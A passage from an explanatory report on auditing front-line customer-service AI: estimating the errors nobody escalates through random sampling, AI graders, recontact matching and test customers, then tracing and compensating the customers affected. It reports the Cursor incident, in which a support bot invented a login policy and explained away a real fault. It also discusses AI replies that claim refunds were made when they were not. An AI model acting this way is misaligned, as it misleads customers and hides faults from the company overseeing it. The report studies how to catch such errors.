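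HHS OIG found that software errors caused some of the wrong payment denials. One insurer's system failed to send certain claims to a person for checking and then picked the wrong tax number, which made an in-network doctor appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered the fault only because HHS OIG had asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. This was ordinary claims software, but front-line AI can fail the same way if the rule for handing cases to staff is wrong.

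### Appeals against platforms' decisions

Online platforms receive far more appeals. In the two years since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These decisions include removing a post, suspending an account or making content harder to find.

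If appealing takes only a few clicks, more users with weak cases will appeal, which lowers the overturn rate even if the platform corrects just as many errors. The 30% overturn rate therefore doesn't mean that platforms make fewer mistakes than insurers.

Nobody can reliably calculate a capture rate for the platforms, because the total number of decisions is uncertain. Platforms report their decisions in a public database and in periodic reports, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the two often disagree. Over half a year, the database recorded 0.17 million actions that YouTube took against users' content on its own initiative, while YouTube's report recorded 29.95 million.

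A user who loses the internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Most of these users had presumably lost an appeal already, so the platforms' own reviewers seem to have missed some errors even after users pointed them out. In Medicare's 2019 sample, by contrast, insurers corrected every error that someone appealed.

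The largest set of results comes from one such body, Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of these (59%).

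Including the default decisions would raise the overturn rate to 88%, which would be misleading because a default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the file. Excluding them is also a problem, because the platforms' failures to send files were concentrated in disputes about suspended accounts. The Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but saw the content and ruled in fewer than 150, overturning the platform's decision in 35% of them. The 59% therefore mostly reflects disputes about individual posts.

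The figure also reflects who filed the disputes. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech filed more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed content, over a third of the total. They objected to posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Their staff know the platforms' rules and can pick out clear violations, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often platforms wrongly leave a post up.

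These cases have one advantage over the insurance figures in that they include errors of leniency. As with an excessive refund, the person who benefits has no reason to object, but other users of a social platform can see the post and report it.

Winning a dispute often changes nothing for the user. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and it still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the campaigners' cases, it knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented. In March 2026 another group reported hundreds of racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League match. The Centre ruled against Instagram in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed online. A capture rate should exclude the rulings on those comments, although an overturn rate would include them, because nobody corrected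 the errors.

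## Finding the errors nobody escalated and repairing them

Government inspectors were able to estimate how many wrong denials Medicare Advantage insurers had left uncorrected because they checked a random sample, including denials that nobody had appealed. A company can audit its customer service AI the same way, by having people check a random sample of the conversations that never reached staff.

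### Deciding what counts as an error

For each conversation, reviewers need the transcript, the policy in force that day, the customer's order and account, and the payment record. If they have only today's policy, they may mark a correct answer from March as wrong because the rule changed in June.

They also need a written rule on incomplete answers. Suppose a customer asks about returning a coat bought in a sale. The AI correctly says that the return period is 30 days but leaves out that the shop doesn't take back sale items, so the customer posts a coat that the shop won't accept.

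Counting omissions as errors can raise the error rate several times over. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) re-checked a sample of calls that the tax agency's own evaluators had already rated. The evaluators had passed every call about business taxes as accurate and complete. The auditors found that 90% were accurate but only 50% were complete, so the error rate was 10% counting only false statements and at least 50% counting omissions too.

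Reviewers should try the rule on a practice batch and rewrite it wherever they disagree. Potts and Sudhof had their two AI annotators do this on 1,000 conversations before the main labelling. Simple agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare, because two reviewers who each marked a random 5% of conversations as wrong would still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. When Potts and Sudhof's annotators worked from transcripts alone, they agreed on 86% of labels, but kappa was 0.62.

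### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from all conversations that never reached a person, including those the vendor counts as abandoned and leaves out of its resolution rate. Waiting a few weeks before checking them gives any refund the AI promised time to arrive.

Reviewers shouldn't see whether the system marked the conversation as resolved or how the customer rated it, because either could lead them to assume the answer was right. Ideally, two people check each conversation separately and a third settles their disagreements.

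The company also needs a sample of escalated cases. For each one, reviewers check whether the AI was wrong and, if so, whether staff corrected the error. They can't rely on staff notes for this, because a worker who wrongly sided with the AI will have recorded no error. Quality checks can also miss errors. In one call that the Canadian auditors re-checked, the evaluator had assessed only one of the agent's answers and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

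### Verification bias

In the worked example, monitoring flags 460 of the 4,600 errors that customers don't bring to staff, or 10%. A company that checks only the conversations flagged by a customer or a program, as many will be tempted to do, will find those 460 errors and miss the other 4,140. The program will then appear to have caught everything, because nobody checked the conversations it didn't flag.

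Statisticians call this verification bias, and it is a familiar problem in medicine. If doctors order a biopsy only after a suspicious scan, they never learn how many patients with clear scans had the disease, so the scan looks better than it is. For the same reason, the 75% that staff correct in the example overstates how well the human tier performs.

### From 23 errors to a capture rate

In the worked example, 90,000 of the 100,000 conversations never reached staff. Suppose the company draws 500 of these at random and reviewers find that the AI was wrong in 23, or 4.6%. At that rate, the 90,000 conversations contain about 4,140 missed errors. Another 860 errors reached staff, who corrected 645 of them, so the estimated capture rate is 645/(860 + 4,140), or 12.9%.

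Another random sample might have contained 15 errors or 32. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range even when errors are rare:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the sample that was wrong, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 23 errors in 500 conversations, the error rate is between 3.1% and 6.8%. That means roughly 2,800 to 6,100 missed errors and a capture rate of about 9% to 18%.

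This range is calculated as if the 860 and the 645 were exact. If the company also checked only 500 of the 10,000 escalated cases, it might find 43 AI errors, 32 of which staff had corrected. The estimate would still be about 13%, but the range would widen to roughly 8% to 20%. Even the wider range is enough to reject a claim that staff catch most of the AI's mistakes.

Reviewers will miss some errors too. The company can measure how many by mixing conversations with planted errors into the sample. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors, the 23 real errors they found probably represent about 29. The estimate of missed errors would then rise to about 5,200, and the capture rate would fall to 10.7%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the corrected estimate of missed errors would still be too low.

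### Sampling more from risky topics

A company can narrow the range without doing more checks by sampling more heavily where it expects errors. Suppose 15,000 of the unescalated conversations are about refunds and disputed charges, and the other 75,000 are about routine matters such as opening hours. The company checks 250 from each group and finds 64 errors in the first and one in the second.

Each refund conversation in the sample represents 60 conversations (15,000/250), and each routine one represents 300 (75,000/250). The estimate is therefore 64 × 60 + 1 × 300, which is again 4,140 missed errors. Without this weighting, 65 errors in 500 conversations would be a rate of 13%, which would imply 11,700 missed errors.

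| Unescalated conversations checked | Missed errors, 95% interval | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 2,800 to 6,100 | 9% to 18% |
| 250 on risky topics and 250 on routine ones | 3,300 to 5,800 | 10% to 15% |
| 2,000 at random | 3,400 to 5,000 | 11% to 15% |

Oversampling therefore gives almost as narrow a range for the capture rate as checking four times as many conversations. However, the result depends heavily on the routine conversations, where the sample contained only one error. A second would have added 300 to the total, so a company shouldn't cut the routine sample much further.

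### What the audit costs

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every conversation, auditing 500 escalated and 500 unescalated conversations would take 500 hours and cost $15,000 at $30 an hour. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so a client whose 90,000 unescalated conversations all counted as resolutions would pay $89,100, and the audit would add about a sixth to that bill.

Fifteen minutes per call may be optimistic. The Canada Revenue Agency reported spending over 130,000 hours on quality evaluations in 2024–25 and reviewed just over 132,000 calls, or about an hour each. At that pace, the same audit would cost about $60,000. But the agency could have checked far fewer calls. It reviewed almost seven times as many as the year before, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada recommended that it work out how many it needs.

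A random sample works well for estimating how many errors there are, but it can easily miss a particular one. If the AI gave the same dangerous answer to 50 of the 90,000 customers, a sample of 500 would have only about a 24% chance of including any of those conversations. Other methods are better at finding errors, although most can't give a reliable total.

### AI graders

An AI grader can read all 90,000 conversations, but it will miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones, so the number it flags isn't the number of errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to measure how often the grader makes each mistake, using a set of cases that people have also labelled, and then correct the total.

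Let *d* be the share of wrong answers the grader flags, *f* the share of right answers it flags by mistake, and *g* the share of all conversations it flags. Then:

true error rate = (*g* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the grader flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the true error rate is 4.6%, it will flag 7.99% of the conversations, or about 7,200. That count overstates the errors by nearly three quarters, and the formula corrects it to 4,140.

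But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the grader really flags 6% of right answers instead of 5%, the same 7,200 flags would mean only about 2,800 errors. To know *f* to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 right answers, which is far more than the 500 conversations they would check in an audit without the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the grader's measured accuracy with confidence intervals, and warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the grader is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. (In the formula, that means *d* − *f* is small.)

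The grader is more useful for choosing which conversations people should check. In this example, 40% of the flagged conversations contain an error, compared with 1.5% of the rest. The company can treat the flagged conversations as its risky group and the rest as its routine group, sample from both and weight the results as before. The estimate then depends on people's judgments, so a bad grader widens the range but doesn't bias the estimate.

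Comparing two versions of the AI needs extra care because the grader may catch a larger share of one version's errors than the other's. Suppose the old and new versions are both wrong 5% of the time, but the new one's mistakes are subtler. If the grader flags 80% of the old version's errors, 50% of the new one's, and 2% of right answers from each, it will flag 5.9% of the old version's conversations and 4.4% of the new one's. The new version will look more accurate even though its error rate is the same. This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says that using one set of human labels to calibrate the grader for several models needs a justification. A company that upgrades its AI should have people label some of the new version's answers before trusting the comparison.

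### Matching recontacts

A customer who gets a bad answer in the chat may phone or email a few days later, and the company can look for these repeat contacts in its records. A contributor to the forum thread started by evidueMaker describes how. The company exports the conversations that the AI closed, with each customer's email address or account number and the time. It also exports the contacts from every other channel, puts email addresses and phone numbers into the same format, and matches the two sets by customer. It then flags any contact within 72 hours of the AI's answer, and repeats the search with a seven-day window to see how much the number changes. Someone then reads a sample of the matches to remove customers who came back about something else.

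Matching is cheap and finds customers who have already shown they want help. But customers noticed only 540 of the 4,140 missed errors in the worked example. If half of those customers came back within a week, matching would find 270 errors, or 6.5% of those missed.

Osmundsen argued that a high AI resolution rate is far stronger evidence when paired with a low recontact rate. That is true, although a believable wrong answer improves both measures.

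### Checking promised actions

Errors in which the AI says it did something it didn't do are the easiest to find, because the company can check every case automatically. Another contributor to the same thread suggests comparing resolved conversations that triggered an action, such as a refund, with the billing system. Any conversation in which the AI said the refund was done but the record didn't change contains an error.

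The company should search the AI's replies for promises, such as "your refund is on its way", and then look for a matching payment. This would be safer than starting from a list of triggered actions, which won't include a conversation where the AI promised a refund but never sent an instruction to the billing system.

The check also doesn't detect when the AI promised the wrong thing. If the AI offered $20 for the broken lamp and paid $20, the records match even though the customer is still owed $70.

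### Test customers with known answers

A company can also have people pose as customers and ask questions whose answers it already knows. The Canadian auditors made 167 such calls to the tax agency between February and May 2025. The agency had reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% every year since 2019, but its agents answered the auditors' general questions about individual taxes correctly only 17% of the time.

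The result depends heavily on which questions are asked. In a sample of real recorded calls, agents were right on 50% of general questions about individual taxes and 93% of questions about a caller's own account. General questions made up only about a fifth of the calls agents answered. The 17% is a good reason to retrain staff on general tax questions, but it isn't the agency's overall error rate.

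The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it got two right. Other public AI tools got five right. With only six questions, we can conclude little more than that Charlie was unreliable. Even if the questions had been a random sample of what people ask, Charlie's true accuracy could have been from about 10% to 70%.

An AI front line makes this kind of testing much cheaper, since a company can ask it thousands of questions overnight without holding up customers. After a wrong answer, a few testers could also object, ask for a person and record what staff do. That would directly measure how often customers who know about an error can reach someone and get it corrected. Testing will still miss errors on questions that nobody thought to ask.

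### Estimating a total from two checks

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch are marked. With errors, the company runs two separate checks and counts how many errors turn up in both:

total errors ≈ (found by first check × found by second check) / found by both

If one check finds 600 errors, another finds 690, and 100 are on both lists, the estimated total is 4,140 errors. The method is tempting because the company doesn't need a random sample.

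This method works only if an error that one check finds is no more or less likely to turn up in the other, which is rarely true in customer service. An AI grader and a recontact search will both tend to find the blatant errors, so they overlap too much. If the overlap were 300 instead of 100, the estimate would drop to 1,380, and the company would conclude that it had already found most of its errors. Checks that look for different things overlap too little. A search for unpaid refunds and a search for wrong return periods might share only ten errors, which would raise the estimate to 41,400. A random sample doesn't depend on this assumption, so the company should use its result if the two estimates disagree.

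### Tracing one error to everyone it reached

Correcting the 23 errors in the sample would help 23 customers, but finding the other customers who received the same wrong answers would do more good.

Suppose a single outdated help page caused 1,000 of the 4,140 missed errors. Five or six of the 23 sampled errors would probably involve the same wrong answer, which should be enough for someone to look for a common source. If staff traced the affected customers and fixed the problem for 900 of them, the capture rate would rise from 12.9% to 30.9%. None of the single changes tried earlier in the worked example, such as doubling the share of customers who notice, raised it above 20%.

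Customers had to trace an error themselves at Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that those who emailed the company got a reply from "Sam", an AI, which said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News. The story spread quickly among programmers, some of whom said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then apologised on Reddit and blamed "a front-line AI support bot". According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, Truell said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. Anysphere also fixed the logouts,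 which seem to have come from a timing fault on slow connections.

The false answer misled customers about the rules and also explained away a real fault, so those who believed it had no reason to keep reporting the logouts. A company that sees an unfamiliar policy in its AI's replies should check whether the product is broken.

Several customers had received the same answer, according to a New York Times excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. The accounts mention one refund and public apologies, but no messages to the other customers. Someone who cancelled because of the invented policy and doesn't read Reddit might still believe it. Anysphere was able to contact these customers, since the AI had answered them by email.

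A language model phrases the same answer in many ways, so searching for the exact wording of an error will miss some of the customers who received it. A company can use an AI grader to search by meaning, then have people confirm the matches and read a sample of the conversations that didn't match. The search should go back to when the error began, rather than when somebody discovered it.

The repair needs checking too. GitHub's *Revenge of the double billing* describes a software error at the code-hosting company that involved no AI. GitHub charged customers twice, ran a program to cancel the duplicates, and thought the problem was solved until a customer reported still having two charges. The program had missed people whose cards had been declined earlier and were being retried. An employee then went through those accounts by hand and refunded each one.

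Meanwhile, the company has to stop the error from recurring. If the AI invented a policy, there is no help page to correct, so the company may have to write one that states the real rule, then ask the AI the same question in many wordings to see whether the false answer comes back.

### Contacting the customers

Some customers need only the right information. If the shop discovers after ten days that its AI has been promising 60 days for returns instead of 30, it can email those customers, and most can still send their parcels back in time. If it waits two months, it has to choose between honouring the promise and refusing people who relied on it.

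Finding misled customers usually costs less than compensating them. Suppose the search for the 1,000 misled customers returns 1,500 conversations, and people spend two minutes confirming each one. That takes 50 hours and costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. If 200 customers have each lost $40, compensation costs another $8,000. The company owes that money whether or not anyone asks for it, though it may feel that it is paying to create complaints.

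How the company words the offer affects how many customers are included. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026), compares an opt-out approach, which includes every affected customer who doesn't decline, with an opt-in approach, which includes only those who reply. Some customers won't reply because they are unaware, busy or vulnerable. If only 300 of the 1,000 customers in the example replied to an opt-in letter, the capture rate would be 18.9% instead of 30.9%. Where the company already knows what it owes and how to pay, it has little reason to make people apply.

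### Who has to do this

Financial firms in the UK have the clearest duty. The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require firms to take reasonable steps to find and fix recurring problems when they handle complaints. Under the accompanying guidance, firms should also consider customers who may have lost out but haven't complained, and whether to contact them. The FCA's Consumer Duty separately requires firms that have harmed retail customers to act in good faith and take appropriate action to put things right.

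The FCA's examples of poor practice could easily apply to a company correcting an AI's errors. One firm compensated customers with open complaints but chose not to look for others with the same problem. Another contacted only current customers, although former ones were also affected. A third refused to pay anyone owed less than £250, and did not consider who those people were. Most AI errors in customer service involve small sums, so such a threshold could exclude nearly everyone affected.

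The FCA doesn't demand a full compensation exercise for every mistake. It approves of how one insurer responded when its system had mispriced a product for one day, with almost no effect on what customers paid. The insurer fixed the fault, told the affected customers and invited them to complain. Firms should also tell the regulator about large problems. Finance Connect's *What customers really want* lists the criteria that apply from June 2026, which include a potential compensation bill of more than £10 million and an average loss of more than £10,000 per customer.

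Other British companies get less specific instructions. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority, says that a company is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee. It advises companies to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the AI's exchanges with customers, and to correct its prompts or workflows quickly if it is getting refunds or cancellation rights wrong. Companies that break the law could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. But the guidance doesn't tell companies to go back to customers the AI has already misinformed, so a company could follow its advice on reviewing and correcting the AI without repairing any past errors.

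Even an organisation that does a lot of checking can neglect this step. The Canada Revenue Agency's 130,000 hours of evaluations led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training for its agents. In one case the Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined, an evaluator found that an agent had given a caller wrong information, but the agency did nothing to correct it.
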